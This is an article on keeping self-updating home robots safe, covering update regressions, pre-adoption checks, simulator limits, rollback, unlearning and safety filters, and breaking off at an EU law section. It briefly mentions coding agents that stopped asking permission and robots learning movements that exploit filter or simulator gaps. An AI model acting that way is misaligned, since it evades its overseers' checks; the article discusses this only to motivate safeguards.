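Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it introduces no new errors. Their compatibility score is the share of old successes that remain successes:

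C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

The robot with 100 chores gives these counts:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeded | 72 | 8 |
| Old version failed | 18 | 2 |

Compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. The new version succeeds at 90% of all chores, so this is about the compatibility we would expect if its failures were unrelated to the old version's. A fully compatible update with the same success rate would keep all 80 old successes and fix 10 of the 20 old failures.

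*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) counts the same regressions as a share of all cases and calls this the negative flip rate. Here it is 8%. A household that gives the robot ten of these chores a day would see nearly one unexpected failure a day, on chores it used to do correctly.

Ordinary training does little to prevent regressions. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every program improved with more data, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports regressions in updates of language models too, sometimes at rates above 60%, with more of them when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. A manufacturer therefore has reason to test small routine updates as thoroughly as large ones.

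Training can also penalise regressions directly. Bansal and colleagues minimise

L + λD

where L is the usual error and D counts the new model's error again, but only on examples that the old model got right. The number λ sets how much those examples matter. Compatibility improved at little cost in accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy fell noticeably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted this penalty to individual users and improved the trade-off by about 13% on average, though the gain varied widely between users. A robot's developers could similarly give more weight to the chores that a particular family no longer checks.

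The compatibility score is harder to interpret for a robot. A program that sorts objects usually gives the same answer to the same input, but a robot may fold a towel well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. If a robot succeeds at every chore 80% of the time, at random, two test runs of the same version would show a compatibility of only about 80%. Testers would therefore have to repeat each chore many times and compare success rates.

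The score also counts a dropped knife the same as a badly folded sock, and it doesn't measure how the robot moves. After an update, a robot might still put every plate away but swing its arm through the spot where someone usually stands. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) defines predictability as whether a person who knows the task and the surroundings can anticipate the robot's motion. It recommends testing learned movements with blocked views and ambiguous human motion, to make abrupt changes in behaviour less common.

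### How people respond when a robot changes

People sometimes prefer a robot that adapts less. In *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), participants had to stop a small robot from falling off a table. One version adapted quickly to what its sensors registered, and the other reacted in a fixed way. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the adaptive robot didn't seem more competent or more like an animal. Participants preferred the fixed robot and found the adaptive one too unpredictable. The adaptive robot also went near the edge more often, which may partly explain the preference.

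In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people taught a robot over five sessions and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Trust fell significantly with only one of three learning methods, from 2.52 in the first session to 1.51 in the last. The researchers label this method "FT", most likely for fine-tuning, which often causes catastrophic forgetting. If so, people probably lost trust because the robot forgot what they had taught it. Much of the fall came between the first and second sessions, so a manufacturer might have little time to correct a forgetful robot before its owner gave up on it.

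### Four checks before the robot adopts an update

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a set of checks for humanoid robots that change themselves. They write s for the robot's state, which covers everything that experience can alter, from its policy to the model of its own body. Experience e produces a candidate for the next state, s′, and the robot may adopt it only if

s′ ∈ C(s)

where C(s) is the set of changes permitted from the present state. A candidate has to pass four checks, with the cheaper ones first:

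1. The change must be small enough for people to detect and reverse if it turns out to be harmful.
2. The new version must pass tests in a simulator or a learned world model.
3. It must be no worse at a protected set of safety skills.
4. It must fit what the robot's users and operators want.

People can also pause learning, return to an earlier version, and lock parts of the robot, such as a tested walking controller, against any change. Of the five safeguards, only this one still works after the robot has adopted an update. Filters on single movements are separate from these five and work whichever version is running.

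The size of a change is hard to define. Many of a robot's weights can shift without much effect on its movements, while one new line in its memory can affect what it does every day. The coding agents that stopped asking for permission had each stored only a short note. A limit on size would therefore have to apply to changes in behaviour as well as in stored numbers.

For the third check, let a(k) be the robot's ability at skill k. The rule is then

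a′(k) ≥ a(k) for every protected skill k

where a′ is its ability after the update. In a home, the protected skills might include stopping for a child, keeping hold of a knife, and putting down a hot pan when something goes wrong. Nguyen and colleagues note that a robot may use such a skill so rarely that its loss barely affects average performance.

Testers should compare each update with more than just the previous version. Tests are never exact, so a manufacturer might accept a measured drop of one percentage point as noise. Twenty updates that each lost one point would then pass, leaving the skill 20 points worse. Comparing every update with the best earlier version prevents this, and so does retraining from a fixed checkpoint if testers compare each result with the same baseline.

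The fourth check matters most when a robot sets its own goals or rewards, because people may not have reviewed them. In a home, this check also has to account for changes in what people want. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot can monitor its surroundings and its own body for change, but gets no clear signal when someone's preferences change.

The proposal also includes penalties, because the robot's long-term goal is to maximise, over its working life,

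useful work − ρ₁D − ρ₂R

where D is the cost of changing faster than anyone can check, R is the cost of lost skills, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ set how much each counts. As with any penalty, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh these costs, but the rule about protected skills holds whatever the gain.

The protected set, which new learning must preserve, should cover results, such as not dropping knives, and leave the robot free to change how it achieves them. Otherwise the robot could not discard the calibration for a part it no longer has.

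### A robot with a new gripper

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the checks with a humanoid whose gripper has been replaced. Its world model learned from the old gripper, so its predictions about grasping are now very uncertain. This uncertainty tightens the limit on the size of a change, and the robot may make only a small correction to its grasp. It checks the result after a few attempts. As it gains experience with the new gripper, the uncertainty falls and the limit allows larger changes.

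This depends on the robot estimating its own uncertainty accurately. If it underestimates its uncertainty about the new hand, it will change too much too early, when its predictions are worst. The new hand also complicates the check on protected skills. If it is more slippery than the old one, the robot may drop more knives even after a good update. Testers should compare the old and new software on the new hand. If both perform worse than the robot did with the old hand, testers should keep the robot away from knives until it improves.

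The same proposal includes four measures of how well a robot handles such changes. Suppose a robot completed 90% of its chores before the replacement and gets one update a week. It completes 50% in the first week with the new gripper, then 65%, 80% and 86%. Recovery means returning to within 5% of the old level, which here is at least 85.5%.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
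| Adaptation rate | 1 divided by the number of updates until recovery | 1/3 |
| Forgetting rate | Best earlier level minus present level, averaged over mastered skills | 3 points |
| Transient cost | Old level minus present level, added up until recovery | 40 + 25 + 10 + 4 = 79 points |
| Safety-regression rate | Share of update steps at which the robot is outside the permitted set | 1 in 50, or 2% |

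For a robot that does 70 chores a week, the transient loss of 79 points means about 55 extra failed chores. Testing only in the fourth week would miss nearly all of them.

The forgetting rate is an average, so it can hide the most important loss. In the example, the robot is as good as ever with plates, one point worse with towels and eight points worse with knives, which gives a forgetting rate of three points. The safety-regression rate has a similar weakness, since it counts all violations equally, however serious they are. It also counts only violations that someone has detected, so a manufacturer with poor tests could report a very low rate.

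### What nobody has built yet

Nguyen and colleagues did not build or test a robot with all these safeguards. They drew on existing research for most of the layers, but added the rule about protected skills themselves and found no humanoid system that explicitly enforces it. They also found that current safeguards largely do not cover changes to the robot's model of its own body. An error in this model is especially serious because a simulator may use the same faulty model to check every other update.

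They also found no accepted benchmark for the whole process, in which a robot learns from its own work while its surroundings and body change. Existing benchmarks mostly score a fixed policy. A robot that chooses its own practice could also score misleadingly well by avoiding tasks it would fail.

Many of the parts for such a benchmark exist. One platform turns phone scans of real places into simulated ones, and another generates more than 100,000 test scenarios and scores them automatically. Nguyen and colleagues regard combining these with planned changes and a list of protected skills as mainly an engineering job, but that seems too optimistic for a home. Someone has to choose the protected skills, decide how much worse a scalded hand is than a broken glass, and find a way to test a robot's behaviour around children without putting them at risk.

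### How an update weakens a safety record

Suppose a robot has done 3,000 chores without harming anyone. If chores are independent, the same 3/n rule as for injury-free hours gives 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000 chores. The rule follows from the chance of completing n chores without harm at a harm rate of p, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A robot that does ten chores a day needs 300 days to complete 3,000.

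That evidence applies only to the version of the robot that did the chores. If the robot updates every week, each version does only 70 chores, and a week without an accident supports only the claim that its accident rate is below about 4% per chore. If it updates every night, each version does ten chores, and the limit rises to about 26%, which is too high to be much use. A robot could therefore go years without an accident even though no version did enough chores to establish a good safety record.

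The old record keeps some of its value because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. If testers could show that a new version acts differently in only 2% of chores, they could concentrate on those. Sixty trials of the changed chores without harm would support a harm rate below about 5% for them, which would add at most about 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the overall rate. Together with the old record, this would support an overall rate below about 2 in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence after allowing for an error in either estimate.

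This is the best statistical argument for small updates, since 60 trials are far easier to run than 3,000. It depends on testers showing that the robot's behavior is unchanged in the other 98% of chores. They could feed old camera recordings to both versions and compare the movements they output, but the recordings may not contain the rare situation in which the versions differ, such as a child reaching for the same pan.

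Checking that a rare failure has not become more common takes far more trials. If the old version drops one knife in 1,000 and the new one drops two, testers would need about 23,000 trials of each, more than any household could supply, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

Frequent updates also make it more likely that a harmful one will get through. If 1 update in 20 is harmful and the checks catch 90% of those, 0.5% of all updates are harmful but still pass. Over a year, the chance of adopting at least one is about 6% with monthly updates, 23% with weekly ones and 84% with nightly ones. A manufacturer could reduce the risk a good deal by letting lessons accumulate and testing them together, although the robot would take longer to adapt and each update would be larger.

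### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can run many more trials than a household can. Nguyen and colleagues cite one that runs more than 100,000 steps a second. At 50 steps per simulated second, it could run 3,000 one-minute chores in about 90 seconds, though wet dishes and crumpled cloth would probably take longer to simulate than the walking it was built for.

More simulated trials reduce chance errors but do not correct a mistake in the simulator. If the simulator makes wet glass too easy to grip, a million trials will give a precise but wrong result. Simulators also differ, and part of what a robot learns in one is evidently specific to it. In one study that Nguyen and colleagues describe, humanoid controllers trained in several simulators at once did 52.8% better when moved between simulators than controllers trained in only one.

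The problem gets worse as the robot ages, because worn joints and a weaker grip make it less like the model that its checks rely on. A learned world model can also make wrong predictions with high confidence, and simulating a chore in that model won't reveal the error the way a broken glass would in a real home.

It is also dangerous to test a robot in the same model it practises in. Practice rewards whatever works in that model, including movements that succeed only because of the model's errors, and those movements will then pass the test. The obvious precaution is to test updates in a separate simulator, preferably one never used in training, and then to try some of the most dangerous chores on a real robot with dummies and blunt knives.

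Simulators are still useful despite these faults, because they can reject many bad updates with little effort. Failing in simulation is a good reason to hold an update back, but passing is weaker evidence for keeping it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often earlier simulated results matched what happened in real kitchens, which manufacturers could measure for each home and publish.

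### Can owners review updates?

Owners know facts about their homes that no simulator includes, such as which cupboard the toddler can reach. But people often fail to notice that software has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), people searched for matching faces in historical photographs while the recognition model sometimes changed without notice. Many had trouble telling when it had changed, and users formed conflicting theories about how the models differed. The paper also describes a Tesla driver who discovered a change while driving, when the car swerved towards a median at high speed after an update in September 2023.

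Even when people know about an update, they tend to assume that it helps. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this with 280 people and a simple simulated agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. Among participants who had no choice about updates, about a third of the updates failed to improve the agent's average score.

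The others could accept or reject each update, and most of them needed a good demonstration to judge it. One group watched the old and new versions of the agent side by side on the board where they had given their corrections. When an update made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Another group watched both versions on a board where the versions' scores differed most, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation works.

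A home robot could use the same idea. After a resident corrected how it stacks bowls, it would show the new stacking and also the chore that the update had changed most, perhaps carrying a full pan. The software in the experiment found the most revealing board by scoring both policies on each one, but a robot would need a simulator to do this, so the owner's review would miss problems that the simulator failed to reproduce. Participants also still misjudged more than a quarter of the harmful updates, in a game much simpler than housework.

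*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that people teach a robot better, and may trust it more, when it shows them what it has learned. The added trust is a benefit only if the robot is trustworthy.

Owners should decide which learned preferences a robot keeps, and the manufacturer should be responsible for physical safety. An owner is the best judge of where the mugs go, and can undo a mistake by moving them. But an owner cannot tell from a short video whether a robot using a new grip will drop one knife in 500, so they shouldn't be asked to approve the grip.

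### Pausing and going back

Home robots have needed a rollback after an ordinary software update that involved no learning in the home. In February 2021, an update left some Roomba vacuum cleaners bumping into furniture and unable to find their charging docks. Griffin (2021) reports in *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update* that owners described them as "drunk" and that their maker, iRobot, said a fix might take several weeks.

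iRobot returned some customers' robots to earlier software. IFLScience quotes an owner whose vacuum still spun around and hit furniture afterwards. The cause is unclear, but one possibility is that a rollback restores the program and leaves behind maps or settings that the faulty version has changed. A robot that learns has much more of this kind of data, including its notes, its stored attempts and any local add-ons.

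A full rollback can be wrong too. If a robot gets a new gripper in May and a rollback in June restores its body model from March, the robot will move as though it still had the old gripper. The manufacturer has to save components such as the policy and the body model separately, and test that an old policy works with the current body before anyone needs to restore it.

A 30 kg robot could hurt someone while a household waits several weeks for a fix. The robot could store its last approved version locally, so that a resident could restore it at once without an internet connection. Pausing learning should be even simpler. A family expecting a newborn or a guest who uses a walking frame might want the robot to stop learning for a month while it carries on with its chores.

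Some pauses could be automatic. Nguyen and colleagues describe a monitor that learns a humanoid's normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when new readings deviate from them, with false alarms in 0.5% of episodes. At ten chores a day, that would mean about one false alarm every 20 days, which most households could probably tolerate. But such a monitor detects unusual readings, so it could miss a harmful habit that looks normal.

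Rolling back an update does not undo damage or injuries the robot has already caused. Rollback also depends on someone connecting the harm with the update, which may take months if the fault is rare.

### Small modules as an answer

According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers increasingly leave a robot's main network unchanged and put new learning into small add-ons, written memories or adjustable settings. This trend could make both testing and rollback easier. One humanoid, for example, takes its maximum pushing force as an input, so an operator can switch from 15 newtons, enough to help someone stand up, to 5, gentle enough to hold a balloon, without retraining the robot. A person can read that setting, test it and change it back.

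A frozen network with a small add-on can also perform well. Two add-ons, each attached to a frozen main network, were tested on humanoids lifting a 6 kg load, heavier than any in their training. The humanoids completed the whole task in 93.3% of attempts when the add-on had separate parts for the load and for the robot's own dynamics, compared with 60% when it combined the two.

Removing a module is safe only if nothing else has come to depend on it. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, gave each of several simulated users a separate add-on module that learned only from that user's corrections. When they deleted one user's module, success on a task with a simulated arm fell from 76% to 2%. Each module had learned while the others were active, so they worked only as a set.

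Deleting all the add-ons would still restore the original robot, and deleting the newest one would restore the version before it. The failure occurs when someone removes an earlier lesson but keeps the later ones. Families will want to do this when a lodger moves out, or when they discover that a visitor taught the robot to throw things.

Pathak and Krishna found a better method for some corrections. They logged every training session in order. To remove one person's influence, they restored the version of the robot from just before that person's first session, then repeated all the later sessions except that person's. In simulation, they compared the result with a robot that had never met the person. When users had corrected the robot by taking over the controls completely, the two robots differed no more than random variation in training would explain.

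The order of the training sessions was essential. Pooling the remaining corrections and training on them all at once produced a different robot, because the latest sessions no longer came last. Order should matter less for a method that always retrains from a fixed starting point on pooled data, since it didn't affect the original training either.

The method failed when users only nudged the robot. A nudge records the action

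a = (1 − α)a(robot) + αa(user)

where α is how far the user moves the robot towards their own choice. With α = 0.3, the recorded correction is 70% the robot's own movement. Suppose a lodger has taught the robot to carry pans at head height and a resident nudges it slightly lower. The recording stored under the resident's name still contains most of the lodger's habit. For nudges of medium strength, none of the methods that Pathak and Krishna tried recovered the robot that had never met the unwanted person.

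Ignoring that person from then on did not always work either. In one test, a user had taught the robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall, and everyone else preferred the other. After eight more rounds of training with the others, 15% of the habit remained because the software kept reusing the old corrections. When the researchers deleted those corrections, the habit almost disappeared.

The log was less useful for finding out who had taught the robot something. It identified a single clearly harmful user in 85% to 95% of runs. But with six users of differing tastes, its ranking of their influence was only weakly related to the true ranking, and no more accurate than counting each person's corrections.

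The users were scripted and had perfectly consistent preferences, and the robots ran on very small networks, so the figures may not apply to a large model in a real home. The causes of the failures probably still apply, because people who share a robot will always be correcting a machine that the others have already influenced.

Small modules therefore answer some of the objections well, because they make it easier to limit what an update can change, test the part that changed, and return to the previous version. They do not make a simulator more accurate, and they make a single lesson removable only if the developers planned for that from the start. A manufacturer that wants to offer such removal should log complete takeovers separately from nudges, record the order of training, and test the removal of each module before the robot relies on it. The log also contains the corrections that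 a person may want erased, so once the removal is done, the company has to delete the log and every saved version that includes those corrections.

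## Keeping a robot's actions safe whatever it has learned

Approval tests will let some harmful updates through, so a household also needs protection that works whichever version of the policy is running. A safety filter can provide this by checking each proposed movement against set limits, however the policy produced it. Because the limits apply only to the robot's actions, they leave it free to learn.

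### How a filter limits speed near a person

Many filters rely on a control barrier function, a number h that measures how far the robot is from breaking a rule. For a robot approaching a person, h can be the distance left before it enters a protected zone around them. The robot keeps the rule as long as h stays at or above zero. The filter allows a movement only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how fast the robot may approach. The less distance is left, the more slowly the robot may use it up.

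Suppose the robot must stay 0.5 m away from someone in a chair, and α is 0.25 per second, the value that Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) used in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*. At 2.5 m from the person, the robot has 2 m left and may approach at up to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 m/s. At 1.5 m the limit is 0.25 m/s, and at 0.7 m it is 0.05 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.4 m/s at 1.5 m, the filter substitutes the permitted movement closest to the proposal, which is the same movement at 0.25 m/s. Because the limit falls with the remaining distance, the robot can keep approaching but never reaches the 0.5 m boundary.

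The condition is harder to meet when the person moves. If someone 2 m away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s, because the gap must still close no faster than 0.5 m/s. If there is a cupboard behind the robot, no movement satisfies the condition.

A filter also needs up-to-date information. In the example, a robot that started 2 m from the edge of the zone at 0.5 m/s would reach it if it didn't check again for four seconds. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that guarantees proved for continuous control do not automatically hold for a filter that checks at intervals or works from delayed data.

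The condition is attractive for a robot that learns because it does not involve the policy. Unlike a penalty in the reward, it applies no matter how much speed or success the robot would gain by breaking it.

### Limits built into the body

Some limits need no software. *Fauna Sprout* (2026) describes a small humanoid that Fauna Robotics built to be light and soft. It is 1.07 m tall and weighs 22.7 kg, with soft outer panels, few places that could pinch a finger, and joints that a person can push back. Conservative limits on joint torque reduce how hard it can push, and its grip is limited to 12 newtons, about the weight of 1.2 kg.

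The robot's low weight, which no update can change, helps most if it falls. Walking at 1 m/s, the robot has about 11 joules of kinetic energy, but toppling over would release roughly 120 joules if its centre of mass is halfway up its body. The same estimate for 1X's NEO, which is taller and heavier, is about 250 joules.

The grip limit is less secure, because a software change could raise it. The robot does have a separate safety system, running on its own processors, that keeps enforcing some limits when the main computer's software fails. A manufacturer could put every force limit in that system, where no learning software could change it.

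In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that hardware limits how safe software can make a robot, since a robot cannot avoid a hazard that its sensors cannot detect. They add that soft materials reduce the harm from inevitable control failures. But a soft, weak robot can still spill boiling water on someone or hand a child a knife. Making a robot too weak to hurt anyone may also leave it unable to lift a full pot.

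### The lamp and the pitcher

A filter that prevents collisions can permit a movement that causes an accident. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Even if the arm lifts the lamp without coming near the pitcher, the cord will drag the pitcher off the table. If h is the distance between the arm and the pitcher, it stays positive throughout the lift, so the filter permits the movement.

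A position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, reports no new experiments but argues that a household robot should keep people, animals and property safe in situations its developers never anticipated, even when it cannot finish its task. The paper describes three ways this protection can fail: the robot may misread the scene, forget an earlier event, or react only when no safe response is left.

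Tsai and colleagues derive two requirements from these failures. The robot's current rule must still match what is needed for safety in the present situation, which they call protection validity. The robot must also still be able to obey the rule, which they call protection viability. In the lamp example, "keep the arm away from the pitcher" is no longer valid, because the pitcher's safety now depends on the cord.

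When the robot cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues want it to look from another angle or ask someone before it moves the lamp. They also propose a test that reroutes the cord but keeps the request, the lamp and the pitcher the same, to see whether the robot changes its behaviour.

### Reading the scene: a sponge and a cup of water

Experiments on real robots show that a filter can take account of what objects are, as well as where they are. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a filter for a robot arm in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*. Software makes a labelled 3D map of the scene from camera images. The system then uses a language model, GPT-4o, to assess whether it is unsafe to hold the object in the gripper above the laptop, whether the arm should slow down near the books, and whether it may tilt the object.

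The software turns each answer into a limit on movement. If a cup of water must not pass over a laptop, the software extends the laptop's forbidden zone upwards beyond the arm's reach. The arm could still carry a dry sponge over the laptop. For extra caution, the software lowers the permitted approach speed, in one demonstration to a quarter of the usual limit at the same distance.

People steered the arm through 40 movements with each kind of filter. For some of these tests, the table shows the average share of time the arm was breaking at least one rule.

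| Object in the gripper | No filter | Collision filter only | Filter with object rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge near books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water near books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Lit candle near balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife near balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. This is some evidence that one filter can constrain different controllers, which a learning robot would need. In a separate bottle-moving task, the filter didn't slow people down. They completed 132 moves an hour with it and 120 without it.

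The zeros mean that the arm obeyed the rules the system had written for itself. If the language model had overlooked a danger, the arm could have caused harm without breaking a rule. On a test set of more than 50 rules, the model found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of the rules it wrote were correct, so it erred mostly on the side of caution. All the scenes were static apart from the object in the gripper, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a child runs past.

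Ravichandran and colleagues gave a walking robot a similar ability with CORE, a system that needs no map or list of rules in advance. A vision-language model generates rules from camera images, such as avoiding the area around a wet-floor sign. Other software finds the sign in the image, estimates its position on the floor, and sets a virtual barrier around the area. The team tested CORE in 30 trials on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Half the tasks were safe, and half would have led the robot into a hazardous area.

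CORE handled 26 of the 30 trials correctly, while a filter that only avoided obstacles stopped none of the 15 unsafe tasks. In one of CORE's four failures, the model wrote an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system missed something relevant or put the boundary in the wrong place. The robot never crossed a boundary that the system had drawn correctly, so better control would not have prevented any of the failures.

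CORE would need considerable changes for a home. The vision-language model takes about four seconds to assess a scene, and in two of 60 simulated trials it recognised a hazard too late. The system also discards position data from within 3 m of the robot, because nearby objects block the camera's view of the wider scene. In many kitchens, this would exclude data on nearly everything relevant to safety.

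### Remembering that the cloth is dirty

A robot can't see some dangers in the present scene because they depend on what happened earlier. In another of Tsai and colleagues' examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. When it later has to wipe a light-coloured chair, the folded cloth looks clean, and the robot might even have "cleaned" in its task record. Sinha and colleagues give a more dangerous example, in which someone has loosened a container's lid, so the robot can no longer safely lift the container by the top.

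Tsai and colleagues propose attaching each restriction to the object it concerns and specifying what evidence is needed to lift it. A robot barred from using a dirty cloth, for example, would have to check that the same cloth was clean before using it, unless an authorised person lifted the restriction. Starting to rinse the cloth, or finishing a step called "rinse", would not be enough. Without the required evidence, the robot could wash the cloth again or use another one.

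The memory experiments in simulated homes suggest that a language model should not be free to rewrite such restrictions. A model that dropped the note about Tomas's illness after a single observation might also drop "this lid is loose" after the container sat on a shelf for a day without spilling. Tsai and colleagues also warn that a memory designed to help with tasks may delete a fact once it no longer helps with the current task.

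### When stopping spills the drink

An emergency stop can injure someone if it makes the robot spill a hot drink. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) tested emergency stops on a robot arm carrying a container of water. In one test, the water was 60 mm deep and the arm was moving at about 0.5 m/s. An ordinary fast stop took 0.72 seconds and tilted the water's surface by 26.4° relative to the container. A stop that allowed for the liquid took 0.99 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.0°.

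Their software models the water as a pendulum. Twenty times a second, it recalculates the fastest stop that should keep the tilt within a set limit, here 5°. The arm can tilt the container or change direction as it slows. At another point in the arm's path, this stop was as fast as the ordinary one and still reduced the sloshing.

The robot needs more room to stop gently. Assuming the arm slowed at a steady rate in the first test, the gentler stop would carry the drink about 7 cm further. A filter that allowed only for the ordinary stopping distance would act too late, and the robot would either hit someone or spill the drink on them. The distance the robot should keep from a person therefore depends on what it is carrying.

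The method relies on knowing the container. When the researchers deliberately made the pendulum 50% too long, the tilt reached 7.7°. Ordinary mugs often have shapes that no simple formula covers. The method also treats every direction as equally dangerous, so it could move the drink towards a person to avoid spilling it.

A humanoid that freezes in mid-step could fall over, even with empty hands. CORE assumes that the robot can always stand still, which is reasonable for a four-legged robot near traffic cones. Tsai and colleagues want a home robot to have at least one safe fallback throughout a task. For example, a robot that cannot deliver a drink might still steady it and put it down away from people, which they count as a safe outcome even though the task has failed.

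### How much of the problem a filter solves

Filters work best for dangers that engineers can describe in advance and sensors can measure, such as speed near a person, contact force, or the edge of a staircase. For these dangers, a filter can make the harm a robot can do depend much less on what it has learned. If practice teaches a robot to rush past people, the filter will still slow it down.

Protection is much weaker against dangers that nobody has described, and practice could make these dangers more common. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that optimisation can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. A robot rewarded for speed could similarly learn whatever fast movements its filter fails to block, such as pulling a tablecloth to bring a plate closer. A manufacturer should therefore record how often the filter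 intervenes and look for accidents in which it did nothing.

Filtering can also disturb the policy. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections can take a robot into situations unlike any in its demonstrations, which its policy never learned to handle. The paper's remedy is to train on more varied demonstrations. If the robot also learns from its corrected movements, the filter will influence what it learns.

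A filter on movements doesn't help when the robot fails to act. It can stop an arm from knocking over a pan, but it won't detect that the robot has walked away and left the hob on. It also does little to make the robot predictable, because a robot that obeys every distance and speed limit can still take a different route through the kitchen after each update.

### When the filter's own perception learns

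Learning can affect a filter through the information the filter uses. If the filter relies on a neural network that learns to recognise people from the robot's camera images, an update to that network can cause the filter to miss someone, even though the filter's own code has not changed. Wang and colleagues warn that when a policy and the model that evaluates it share data and internal representations, one error can mislead both.

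CORE relies heavily on one network, a vision-language model, to detect hazards. CORE's designers calculate that the robot will avoid hazardous areas on at least 90% of journeys. They assume that the model has a 75% chance of detecting a hazard at each look, a cautious estimate based on the 85% they measured, and that it gets about three looks before the robot covers 4 m. If the looks were independent, the model would miss a hazard all three times about 1.6% of the time. If it kept missing the same hazards, the failure rate could be 25%, as the researchers acknowledge.

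Replacing the model would invalidate the calculation. On 100 test images, the chosen model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote correct rules 88% of the time. Another model of similar size scored 52.5%, and a smaller one scored zero because it did not produce rules in the required format. A fourth scored 75% but took 26.6 seconds per image, during which the robot could travel more than 9 m at its top speed. Newer models should do better, but a manufacturer would have to remeasure the detection rate and delay after each change. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) still describes current vision-language models as too unreliable to decide alone what counts as a failure.

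Some filters also depend on a learned world model to predict what an action will do. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested such filters on a simulated car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. One existing filter compares several predictions and becomes more restrictive when they disagree. The predictions were all wrong in the same way, so the filter did not become more restrictive and the car crashed.

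Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the sensors then show. It uses recent errors to set a radius q around the next prediction, and judges safety by the worst state within that radius:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

Here ẑ is the predicted state, V(z) is the safety score of state z, and V̄ is the cautious score that the filter uses. Suppose a backup policy takes over when V̄ falls to 0.2 or below. When predictions are accurate, q is small and the worst nearby score might be 0.35, so the robot continues. After several bad predictions, q grows, the worst nearby score falls to 0.1, and the backup takes over.

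The researchers compared four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best older one. However, it reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, and it has no formal guarantee of safety. It also relies on a learned network to interpret the camera images. If an update left that network unable to detect glass, the predictions and observations could agree even as the arm hit a vase.

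Retraining can change how much movement a fixed numerical limit allows. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes how it can alter the scale that converts a policy's output into movement. Suppose an output of 1 means 0.4 m/s and a filter caps the output at 0.5, so the arm moves at no more than 0.2 m/s. If an update trained on faster movements makes an output of 1 mean 0.8 m/s, the same cap allows 0.4 m/s. Engineers can avoid this by applying the limit after the conversion, in metres per second, and checking the measured speed against it.

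Freezing the filter's perception network avoids these changes, but a frozen network won't recognise a new kind of baby chair, and it may do worse as the camera lens gets scratched. If the network keeps learning, it can regress like any other learned part. Regressions matter more in the filter because it is there to catch the policy's mistakes.

A manufacturer could handle this with two layers. The inner layer would limit speed, force and distance using simple sensors and fixed code that learning cannot alter. The outer layer would use learned perception and memory to add rules about hot drinks, cords and loose lids. The robot could add a restriction by itself, but removing one would require evidence or approval from someone authorized to give it. In Tsai and colleagues' example, a guest asks the robot to fetch something from a room that the owner has closed to it, but the request does not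 change the owner's rule. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) suggests a similar fallback, in which the robot switches to a more conservative filter whenever its inferences become unreliable.

The inner layer would still allow the lamp accident, because its sensors would register only a slow arm at a safe distance from everyone. The outer layer might prevent it, but a robot that can only add restrictions will accumulate unnecessary ones. If 40% of new rules were wrong, as in the test of GPT-4o, the robot might soon refuse to carry water anywhere in the kitchen. Someone would then have to decide which rules to remove and test each removal as thoroughly as any other update.

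## The law on machines that keep learning after they are sold

Fixed limits on speed and force would protect a household whatever its robot had learned, but a manufacturer may leave them out unless the law requires them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and mentions machines with "self-evolving behaviour".

Three other EU laws matter for home robots. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that could endanger people. The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer product risks that more specific laws don't address, and the Product Liability Directive sets the rules for compensating people injured by products.

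### Machine or household appliance?

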